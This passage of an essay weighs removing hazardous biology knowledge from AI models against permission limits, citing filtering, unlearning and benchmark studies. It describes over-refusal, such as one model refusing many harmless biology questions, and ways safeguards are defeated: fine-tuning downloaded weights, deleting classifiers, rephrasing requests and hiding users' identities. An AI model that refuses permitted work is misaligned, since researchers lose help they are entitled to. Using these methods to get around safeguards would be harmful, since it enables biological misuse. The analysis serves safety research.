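# What is lost when a dangerous AI capability is removed for good

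## Removing a capability and forbidding its use

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have two broad ways to keep a model from helping someone make a weapon. With capability removal, they change the model or its training material so that it cannot do the task, even for a person with every right to ask. With a permission limit, they leave the ability in the model and restrict its use with a rule, a trained refusal or a filter. The choice is hardest when knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm. Biology is the usual example. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge used to manufacture vaccines overlaps with that used to make biological weapons.

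A researcher at a vaccine laboratory might ask a model whether new mutations in a virus's surface protein would let the virus evade the antibodies that the current vaccine produces. A vaccine designer needs the answer to update the vaccine, but someone who wanted to defeat the vaccine would ask the same question.

Suppose the model learned virology in training and its developer then blocked the topic. To help the researcher, the developer has to check who is asking and why, then lift the block for that account. Bureaucracy can make this slow, but the work is clerical and the model doesn't change. If the developer instead left virology out of the training data, the same check is still needed, but someone also has to gather the missing papers, train the model on them, and test whether its new answers are right and its old ones still are.

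Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses a version of the blocked arrangement. *Made with Fable 5.1*, in which Anthropic announced a September 2026 release, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two sets of safeguards. The public version, Fable 5.1, passes questions about life-science research to Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos 5.1 is closer to a full version and keeps the capability available to users the company has vetted. The design dates from June, when Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the earlier Fable 5 as handing higher-risk queries to lower-performing models. A vaccine researcher therefore gets some help from the public version and could get better help once the company accepts an application.

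### How a model acquires knowledge, and where a limit can go

A model is a network of many small units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and these strengths are called parameters, or weights. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake so that the model does slightly better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, stresses that the model discovers the resulting patterns from data and that no programmer writes them in. A fact about a virus is spread across the weights, mixed with what the model has learned about grammar and chemistry, so a developer cannot simply look it up and delete it.

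Fine-tuning is further training, done afterwards on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to make a model polite, good at a particular job, or unwilling to discuss certain things. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive them.

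A developer can limit a dangerous capability in five places. Pretraining data filtering leaves hazardous documents out of the training data. After pretraining, unlearning edits the model's parameters to suppress particular knowledge. Refusal training teaches the model to decline hazardous requests. A classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, blocks or reroutes those it detects as hazardous. The developer can also attach rules to user accounts, so that the response depends on who has logged in.

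The table lists the limits from easiest to hardest to undo. Filtering and unlearning aim to remove a capability, while the rest are permission limits. Unlearning doesn't reliably remove the capability, though. Roland and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few examples quickly restored the suppressed knowledge.

| Where the limit sits | What a developer does to lift it | What an attacker does | What a government order achieves |
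|---|---|---|---|
| User accounts | Changes a setting | Steals or invents an identity | Access for whomever the order names |
| Classifier | Switches it off or adjusts it | Disguises the request, or deletes the classifier if holding the weights | Access as soon as the developer complies |
| Trained refusals | Fine-tunes briefly, or uses a copy without them | Rephrases the request, or fine-tunes if holding the weights | Access after a short delay |
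| Parameters (unlearning) | Goes back to a saved copy, or fine-tunes | Fine-tunes on a few examples, if holding the weights | Access after a short delay |
| Training data (filtering) | Collects the missing material, trains on it and tests the result | Needs the weights, the material and the skill to use both | A project that starts now and finishes later |

Much of the attacker's column depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a commercial chatbot keeps them on its own servers, and outsiders can only send in requests. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so account rules don't apply and the user can choose not to run a classifier, which is a separate program. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would be in the same position. Filtering is the only limit that still gives real resistance in these cases, but it only makes the capability harder to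 restore. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of reversing it at under $100 for the models it examined, provided the attacker already has suitable data.

### What persistence buys, and what it costs

Permission limits depend on judging users, who can lie. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a case that became public in September 2026. Anthropic had cut off several users who hid their locations and the purpose of their work. One reached Claude from an unsupported region through virtual infrastructure in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Another case involved a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study, among other things, how it spreads and evades immunity. Such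 research can be legitimate, and Anthropic could not determine whether this was. It closed the accounts because the users had combined sensitive work with concealment. If they had lied more carefully or split the project into enough innocent-looking pieces, the company might have had no evidence to act on.

Removing a capability is attractive because nobody can get a model to recite papers that it never processed. A thief cannot unlock the capability with a stolen password, and a government that becomes hostile or careless cannot order a developer to hand over a capability the developer does not have. Removal also stops the developer's future managers from offering the capability if they come under pressure from a very large customer or a rival with looser rules. It matters most for open-weight models because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, no one can recall a model after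 release.

The protection is incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which had never learned the hazardous biology, could still answer questions about it well when given the relevant passage, so an attacker who has the right paper can paste it in. The researchers think this matters less than it seems to, because someone who can find the paper can also read it without a model. They also see a use for it, since a company could open a database of dual-use papers to trusted users only. That would help a vaccine researcher whose question is answered in a document, but it would help less with a problem that requires the judgement gained from learning a whole field.

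Permanently removing a capability makes it unavailable to everyone. This is why removal works against impostors and hostile governments, but it also prevents legitimate use by a vaccine laboratory, or by a health ministry that issues a lawful order during an outbreak.

Removal also makes mistakes more expensive to correct. Any limit on biology will catch harmless questions at first, but a developer that has only forbidden the use can correct this while the model is in service. Anthropic reported in September that its newest biology safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine than those that launched with Fable 5 in June, and it applied the improvement to Fable 5 itself. A developer that filters too much out of the training data finds out after paying for the training run, and can't fix the mistake by adjusting a threshold.

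How much the vaccine researcher loses depends on how narrowly the developer chooses what to remove. In *BioTIER*, a set of 542 test questions for AI models, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) argue against treating all of biology the same way. They would leave only a very narrow set of topics out of training data, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or get around the screening of DNA orders. They would keep general methods of virus engineering in models that verified scientists can use, and models would always answer questions about ordinary biology. Under that scheme, the researcher's question about mutations probably falls in the middle group, so a credentials check would be enough to get an answer.

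Real filters have been less precise. The keyword filter that O'Brien and colleagues applied to their pretraining text removed about one document in twelve, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their tests found no harm to unrelated abilities, but vaccine work is related to what they removed. Marshall and colleagues themselves describe the edge of the dangerous region as a gradient, and Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to cleanly separate wanted and unwanted abilities that overlap heavily.

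### An earlier version of the problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described much the same trade-off in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a different danger, a machine far more intelligent than the people trying to control it. One method he examined was "stunting", or running the system on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting the data it can process. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, presents this as a dilemma, since too much stunting makes the system just another piece of dumb software and too little lets it overcome the handicap. Bostrom doubted that withholding data would be enough, because even a narrow set of facts, about peptide chemistry for instance, may imply much that the people who compiled it never noticed.

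Here the danger comes mainly from the person using the model, so not all of this carries over. Stunting a model too much still does harm, in this case to the vaccine researcher. It is less clear whether models will overcome the handicap by inference. So far, filtering seems to become both more protective and more harmful to legitimate work as models grow, although one might expect larger models to be better at inferring what was filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues, working with protein models, and Roland and colleagues, working with language models, both found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. But neither group tested models above 5 billion parameters, which is small next to the leading commercial systems, and a model whose text predictions lack some knowledge may still be able to reason its way to it.

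*Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, raises another worry: if a developer limits one AI, an unlimited AI from a less careful developer may overtake it. Much the same worry applies to removing a capability. In dual-use biology, it weakens the case for removal by a single company, whose model would lose the defensive use while an attacker used a different model. It weakens the case much less if that company's model is well ahead of the others, or if several developers remove the same capability.

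### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People who object to removal often call it irreversible, and the word covers three quite different situations.

In the strict sense, removing an ability for good means that no one can restore it, at any price or after any wait. This is rarely true of AI. The knowledge can come back as long as the papers exist and someone can train a model on them, and the small sums that Maiwald and colleagues report suggest that computing may be the smallest obstacle. The strict sense better fits the opposite mistake, which is letting a model with a dangerous ability spread. Once the model is on thousands of private computers, no amount of money can get it back or restore lives lost to a weapon it helped to make.

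A capability can also be restored too late to be useful. The restoration time runs from when someone recognises the need to when a tested model can meet it, and the deadline it has to meet is outside the developer's control. A four-month delay is a nuisance to a ten-year vaccine programme, but a team that must choose a vaccine design within three weeks would have to choose without the capability.

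The remaining possibility is that restoration is feasible but no one will pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Roland and colleagues think training a separate model for each group of users would be prohibitively expensive at that scale. Fine-tuning an existing model would be far cheaper if it worked well enough, but there would still have to be demand for the capability. Few customers need advanced virology, and a company that restores a hazardous capability risks its reputation for a small market.

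In a crisis, the delay in restoring a removed capability matters most. Once people are dying, governments that were unwilling to pay may find the money within days. More money can speed up data collection, training and testing, but only up to a point, and a frightened government will be most tempted to skip the safety tests. Even a capability that seems cheap to restore may therefore not be ready in time for the emergency in which it is needed.

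Anyone deciding whether to remove a capability has to answer several questions, and the order matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Which legitimate work uses the capability, and how much worse would that work go without it? If the loss is close to nothing, removal is cheap and there is little left to decide.
2. How long would restoration take, and how much warning would the need give? If the warning is longer than the restoration time, and someone has committed the money, removal is a delay that planners can live with.
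3. If restoration would come too late, how much is it worth to keep the choice open while nobody knows which emergency is coming?
4. Does that estimate hold up against past decisions of the same kind, and against real outbreaks, including needs that no one had listed beforehand?
5. Can the developer keep a full version without making theft much more likely?
6. Who may use the full version, who gives permission, and how quickly can they give it in an emergency?
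7. Would misuse or theft still do harm so great, and so impossible to undo, that permanent removal is the better choice even at the price the earlier answers have set?

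## Finding out what legitimate work would lose

Protective and harmful biology overlap because people who defend against a disease or a poison have to study it, and often have to make some of it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two examples. Scientists must grow a pathogen to produce a live vaccine against it. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research that isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A model that had never learned how laboratories grow dangerous viruses, or how venom acts on the body, would be less useful both to people who want to cause harm and to people who develop such medicines.

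In other cases, legitimate researchers and attackers want the same finding. SecureBio points out in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that forecasts of how a pathogen will evolve help health agencies prepare but can also reveal gaps in human immunity. The vaccine researcher who asks which mutations evade antibodies wants a small forecast of this kind.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, measured how close hazardous questions lie to ordinary virology questions inside a model with 14 billion parameters. They took the hazardous questions from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that researchers use as a stand-in for knowledge a weapon maker would want, and the virology questions from MMLU, a broad exam for AI models. They recorded the model's internal activity just before each answer and plotted it in two dimensions. The region that held 90% of the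 hazardous questions also held 43% of the virology questions. A safeguard can easily block a harmless virology question by mistake when it lies near hazardous ones on such a plot.

### Listing the work and sorting the knowledge

To find out what removing a capability would take away from legitimate work, a developer should first list protective tasks with the people who do them. A vaccine laboratory, for example, predicts which mutations will let a virus escape the current vaccine, chooses a strain, grows it and measures how much virus a culture contains. A public health laboratory designs diagnostic tests and interprets the genomes of new samples. The developer then needs to know what knowledge each task uses and what the scientists would turn to if the model couldn't help. If a specialist program or an experienced colleague would do as well, the loss is small, though it will grow as laboratories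 come to rely on AI.

The next step is to rate each piece of knowledge twice, once for how much it would help an attacker and once for how much protective work depends on it. Vaccine makers, for example, need to grow viruses every day but hardly ever need to get an order past a DNA supplier's screening. A rating for danger alone would put knowledge of both near the top of the list for removal.

BioTIER is a ready-made version of this sorting. Marshall and colleagues defined its three classes by the harm misuse could do, the potential for misuse and the scientific need for the knowledge. Fifteen specialists with doctorates then wrote the questions by hand, and each question had to pass three rounds of review.

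| Class | What it covers | Questions | Who should get an answer | What to do with the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens, evading DNA screening, judging the pandemic potential of engineered organisms | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted people who check that the removal worked | Remove it |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | General methods of virus engineering, measuring and repeatedly culturing pathogens | 149 | Verified scientists under institutional oversight | Keep it for models with controlled access |
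| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and harmless or widely known facts about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone | Keep it |

If a developer could remove only the first class, as Marshall and colleagues advise, a vaccine laboratory would lose little. But even the first class has some protective use. A health agency investigating a suspicious outbreak might urgently want to judge the pandemic potential of an engineered organism.

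Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The most cautious, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of the questions in the two restricted classes but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its mistakes were mostly on harmless questions close to dangerous subjects, and much vaccine research is also close to those subjects. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became more cautious with little change in its answers to harmless questions. Within a few weeks, it went from refusing 45.5% of the restricted questions to refusing 73.5%.

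These scores can't measure what legitimate work would lose from removal, though, because BioTIER checks whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is right. A model that had lost half its biology knowledge could answer all 144 harmless questions, get many of them wrong and still earn a perfect score. The test also counts refusing a question in the middle class as correct, since it assesses what the general public can obtain. A model can therefore do very well on BioTIER and be of little use to a professional. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5, which was passing virology and toxicology questions to a weaker model, was not yet usable for professional biology research.

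### Comparing a model with and without the knowledge

A developer can measure the loss by training two models that differ only in the removal and asking both three groups of questions. A lower score on hazardous questions shows that the removal worked, and a lower score on unrelated questions shows general damage. The third group comes from the same field as the hazardous questions but has legitimate uses, and the vaccine laboratory's loss should appear there.

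Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether a developer could preserve more useful knowledge by removing single tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) from training data instead of whole documents. Because their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to show real weapons-related abilities, they used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and biology for the adjacent one.

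A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version of the method, the model could read these tokens but did not learn to predict them, and in the other, a blank placeholder replaced them. For comparison, Rathi and Radford also trained models on text without any of the documents that a second classifier judged to be medical.

Filtering whole documents was wasteful. The second classifier flagged 18% of them, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical, so the filter removed about as much non-medical text as medical text. It also missed many medical passages in documents about other subjects, since about 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters on models with 521 million parameters. For the same drop in performance on medicine, token filtering consistently reduced performance on biology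 less than document filtering did.

The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, which Rathi and Radford call a 7,000-fold slowdown. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Biology scores fell slightly after token filtering, while scores in other sciences and the humanities held up.

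This is good evidence that a developer can remove a field without much harm to neighbouring fields, but it is less reassuring for people who work in the removed field. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine included virology and immunology, so their filter would have removed knowledge the vaccine researcher needs. A real filter would have to separate dangerous virology from useful virology, which is harder than separating medicine from biology, and Rathi and Radford say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

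A filtered model may also give a confident wrong answer where it has lost knowledge. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one of the token-filtered models listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Few people would believe that, but a stronger model could make mistakes that are harder to spot. A test of adjacent knowledge should therefore count confident wrong answers separately from refusals and admissions of ignorance, because a scientist who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

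### When ignorance makes a model a worse judge of danger

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model may also make it worse at recognising hazards, and so worse at telling a dangerous question from a harmless one. The best evidence comes from Lee and colleagues at the AI laboratory of the South Korean company Naver, who deliberately keep the hazardous knowledge in the model.

Their method, Token Inoculation, ties that knowledge to a marker, a special token that has no meaning at first. They start with a collection of texts on hazardous biology and score each sentence by whether its wording is closer to the vocabulary of manipulating pathogens or treating patients. They put the marker in front of the sentences that score above a threshold, about 40% of the total, and continue the model's pretraining on the result. Then they fine-tune it on questions about the same material, so that it learns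 to give the hazardous answer when the marker comes before the answer and to refuse otherwise. The company running the model never supplies the marker to the public, so the public gets the refusal. Typing the marker into a question doesn't help users get the hazardous answer, and in their tests it slightly raised the share of refusals.

Lee and colleagues compared the method with ordinary refusal training and with several kinds of unlearning. The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter model. RMU, the strongest unlearning method, represents that group. The first two columns come from multiple-choice tests. In the last two, the model had to write its own answers to virology questions.

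| Version of the model | Hazardous questions right | Biology, virology and non-science questions right | Written virology answers right | Written virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 22.9% | 72.7% | 24.7% | 0% |

Refusal training protected best against hazardous questions, but it also made the model refuse harmless ones. On the multiple-choice version of the virology test, the model refused 97 of 166 questions. With Token Inoculation, it refused 33. Unlearning caused no refusals in virology, but it led to more wrong answers. It also protected less well than Token Inoculation when the model wrote answers to hazardous questions. Although 91% of the unlearned model's answers were wrong, 13.8% of all its answers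 contained details that at least one of three AI judges considered usable for harm, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation.

A vaccine researcher would do best with Token Inoculation, though a model using it would still refuse a fifth of the multiple-choice virology questions and nearly a third of the written ones. The method is also a permission limit and, as Lee and colleagues present it, does not protect against someone who steals the weights.

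Lee and colleagues also tested whether hazardous knowledge itself makes refusals more precise. They varied the share of correct answers in the marked fine-tuning data from 30% to 100% and kept the examples of refusal the same. The models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while answering related harmless ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs. Lee and colleagues think that a model that can work out the answer bases its refusal on what that answer would contain, while a model that can't has only the question's subject and wording to go on.

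Rathi and Radford's results appear to conflict with this. They trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model trained with placeholders instead of medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more questions on other subjects. They suggest that the task was easy because the model only had to separate familiar material from unfamiliar. The filtered models did much worse at distinctions within medicine, such as telling neurology text from infectious disease text. The model trained on filtered documents did poorly even on the easier task, refusing general questions almost as often as medical ones.

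The two results are compatible. A model can learn to refuse all questions about a field it doesn't know, but it needs some knowledge of the field to tell harmful questions from legitimate ones, which the vaccine researcher needs it to do. The evidence is indirect, since Lee and colleagues did not filter a model's pretraining data and Rathi and Radford did not test real biological hazards.

If the effect is real, it matters beyond refusals, because protective work also depends on recognising hazards. Companies that sell DNA have to spot dangerous orders, and biosafety committees have to notice when a routine proposal could produce something harmful. Marshall and colleagues describe a test, BioSecBench-Refusal, with 46 research tasks that each conceal a biosecurity hazard that an AI agent should point out. A developer could run both versions of its model through a similar test before deciding.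 Filtering also requires a classifier that can recognise hazardous material, so a developer that removed the knowledge from all its models would find it harder to build the next filter.

### Why developers disagree about the cost

Anthropic researchers have reached different conclusions about filtering pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that it did very little harm to useful abilities. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without the text that a classifier had flagged as relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filtered model scored 30.8% on hazardous questions, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance. Scores for code, prose, general knowledge, and ordinary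 chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. Chemistry and biology suffered most, however, when the researchers made the filter too aggressive.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing. Testing a model that has barely learned the hazardous material can't show what else a strong model would lose if that material were removed.

Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it also screened the training data of its new open-weight model for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters it had built for GPT-4o, one of its commercial models.

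Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company had decided against this approach for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the material directly about weapons had made little difference to what the models could do. Wei expected that making them unhelpful to a weapon maker would mean removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and that science would lose a lot as a result. Wei also expected filtering to become less reliable as models get better at doing their own research with search tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a way around them.

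Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before anyone drew conclusions from it. O'Brien asked how much adjacent knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in danger, whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or a more careful multi-stage filter, and whether it had tried to repair the damage with further training on safe material. O'Brien also asked whether the tests were like textbook questions or experts had designed them around practical work, and wondered whether Anthropic had run these experiments at all or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

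One of the questions, what should replace the documents a filter removes, came from O'Brien's own experience. O'Brien's team had found that adding text on general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Their model of about 7 billion parameters scored close to chance on the test of hazardous knowledge, with no notable loss in college-level biology.

Wei gave no figures, so the claim about how much legitimate work would lose is hard to check. One reason to take it seriously is that it concerns larger and more capable models than any in the published experiments. Some of the disagreement also comes from different goals. O'Brien's team wanted to remove specific knowledge from a small open-weight model, which has few other defences. Wei wanted a leading commercial model to be useless to a weapon maker even when it could search for information, and could use classifiers instead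 of filtering. Filtering could take little away from legitimate work for the first purpose and a great deal for the second.

An estimate of what legitimate work would lose is therefore of little use without an estimate of how much protection removal would provide. If Wei is right, a filter narrow enough to spare the vaccine laboratory would also do little to hinder an attacker using the same model.

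### Losses that an average hides

Both Chen and O'Brien relied partly on broad exams to show that useful knowledge had survived. Such exams can miss severe damage to a small speciality, as an experiment by Maiwald and colleagues shows. They compared protein language models trained with and without viral proteins. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from text.

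One of their tests is close to the vaccine researcher's question. It uses laboratory experiments in which scientists measured the effects of many different mutations to a protein. The model ranks the mutations, and its score is the correlation between its ranking and the experimental ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The test included 186 experiments on non-viral proteins and 31 on viral ones.

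For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, filtering left the non-viral score almost unchanged and lowered the viral score by 0.124. The average over all 217 experiments fell by less than 0.02. A developer that looked only at this average could easily conclude that the filter had done no harm.

Even the viral average hides large differences between families. The score for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, fell by 0.34, while the score for the influenza family fell by only 0.02. A filter that would hardly affect a laboratory working on influenza vaccines could therefore seriously set back one working on HIV. These figures rest on six experiments for retroviruses and nine for influenza, and Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a loss in only one family, the retroviruses.

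Tests on small models can also understate the loss in larger ones, because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the filtered protein models improved almost as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only about 36% as much on viral ones.

Developers of language models need similarly specialised tests. Anthropic acknowledges in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that its experiments on removable knowledge measured how well models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. Several tests, some of them described by Marshall and colleagues, come closer to laboratory work. LAB-Bench covers searching the literature, understanding protocols and interpreting figures. ABC-Bench tests AI agents on longer tasks, such as programming laboratory robots that handle liquids. The Virology Capabilities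 Test compares models with human experts at troubleshooting experiments.

The virology test covers dual-use methods, so a lower score could mean that the developer has made the model safer, deprived a vaccine laboratory of good advice, or both. To find out which, the developer has to go back to the list of protective tasks and check which of the failed questions cover methods those tasks need.

Even a specialised test may be a poor guide to what happens in the laboratory. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, with or without help from mid-2025 language models. The help made no statistically significant difference overall, but it showed signs of a benefit on some steps. So many participants in both groups failed to complete the work that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It is also weak evidence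 about experienced vaccine researchers, who can put advice to better use, and about the much stronger models of late 2026. A developer could learn more by giving both versions of its model to such researchers and comparing their speed and number of mistakes. That would be slow and expensive, but the developer could do it before removal, while the full version still exists.

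## Estimating how long it would take to get the capability back

The better a filtered model resists retraining, the longer it protects the public from someone who has downloaded or stolen it. But a vaccine laboratory that needs the missing knowledge in an outbreak may have to wait longer too. If attackers and defenders faced the same obstacles, each extra week of protection would delay the laboratory by a week. In practice, a developer starts with several advantages over an attacker, but it also has to do work that an attacker can skip, such as checking that the restored model gives correct answers.

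### What a developer has that an attacker may lack

A developer can keep the documents its filter removed, but an attacker has to find equivalents. O'Brien and colleagues, who released their models to the public but withheld the documents they had filtered out, think that good data may become the attacker's main bottleneck, more than computing power. They point out that the WMDP test questions and accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, though they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

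A developer also has copies of the model from earlier in its training. If it used unlearning, it can restore the capability at once by going back to a copy from before the unlearning. If it filtered the training data, no copy ever had the capability, but an old copy may still save time. O'Brien's team trained its models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material, half of it scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, and questions with answers. A developer could start from the copy saved after the first stage and repeat only the second, with the missing documents put back. O'Brien's team didn't try this, so we can only guess how well it would work.

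The estimate also depends on the attacker's computing power and expertise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of AI safety methods, notes that training a model to be safe takes substantial computing resources, large datasets and access to the systems that train the model. Restoring a capability takes much the same resources. An attacker can rent computers but may not know how to use them to restore a capability.

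For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss further to make it as good at biology as they could. OpenAI had screened the model's original training data for hazardous biology. After the further training, gpt-oss performed about as well across four of SecureBio's tests as o3, an advanced closed model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier. But OpenAI didn't report how many examples or training steps this took, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, so the result is little help in estimating how long restoration would take.

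### How long a filtered language model holds out

*Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien's team published in August 2025, gives much more detail. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training data.

To build the filter, the researchers had another language model read 15,231 papers on the stand-in topics and list technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere. The final list had 6,178 terms. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of documents in the first stage of training and 9.36% in the second. A weaker version worked the same way in the first stage. In the second, a classifier checked the flagged documents, and the filter removed only those the classifier also labeled hazardous, which was 4.96% of documents. Other text replaced the removed documents, so every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

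Even the weaker filter removed some documents that seem irrelevant to the capability, such as a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 and an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. A developer restoring the capability could leave such documents out.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
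| Hazardous knowledge, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Plausible next sentence (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Random guessing scores 25% on the two tests of hazardous knowledge. The filtered models scored about that when they couldn't see the options, but about ten points higher on multiple choice. Some of that gap is probably test-taking skill. On the original WMDP test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and O'Brien's team discarded 405 questions because three other models could answer them without seeing the question. On the general tests, the strong filter lowered the model's score by less than two points at worst.

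The team then tried to undo the filter's effect. They fine-tuned the models on 24,453 biology papers, going through them twice, for a total of 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text.) Safeguards that other researchers had added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text, failed even when the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. The biology papers raised the filtered models' scores, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the scores stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. They claim only "tamper-resistance" because they expect enough good data to undo the filter's effect eventually.

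Maiwald and colleagues read the result less favourably and say that recovering the lost performance takes at most 10,000 steps. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, who could let the computer run for a few more hours. O'Brien's team concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. A developer planning a restoration would be safer treating 300 million tokens as a minimum.

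Restoring the capability in a real emergency would probably take more work. The filter had lowered the two hazardous-knowledge scores by only 8 to 12 points, and even the unfiltered model did not perform at expert level. The fine-tuning papers also came from the same collection used to write the test questions, whereas a vaccine researcher facing a new variant would be asking about something that no paper covers yet.

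### Putting the missing papers in the prompt

A developer may be able to restore part of the capability without training. O'Brien's team took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each. The filtered models did little better than guessing on their own, but came close to the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this improvement, but no combination of defences worked once the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

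The result gives defenders a way to recover part of the capability. A model can use papers in its prompt immediately, so a health agency with the right ones could start work the same day, while the developer prepared a proper restoration. The developer could also combine the papers with a short round of fine-tuning, as O'Brien's team did.

The test was too easy to show that this fully restores the capability. The team had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract at hand. Predicting which mutations will defeat a vaccine is much harder, and some of the relevant findings may not be published. Even with the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may do best when it can combine the text in its prompt with its own knowledge. Today's leading models read and reason far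 better than these did, so they may lose less from filtering, but they would still need someone to find the right papers.

### A genome model that never saw human viruses

Evo 2 learns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training its largest version, with 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those that infect bacteria.

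As a result, the model predicted the sequences of human viruses poorly, and its ratings of mutations in their proteins did not correlate with the effects measured in laboratories. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the output was effectively random. However, Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, confirms that the team released the weights and the training code, so anyone can attempt that training.

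Boyi Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) did try, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. (Boyi Wei is at Princeton and is not Jerry Wei of Anthropic.) Their BioRiskEval tests measure how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of a virus. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

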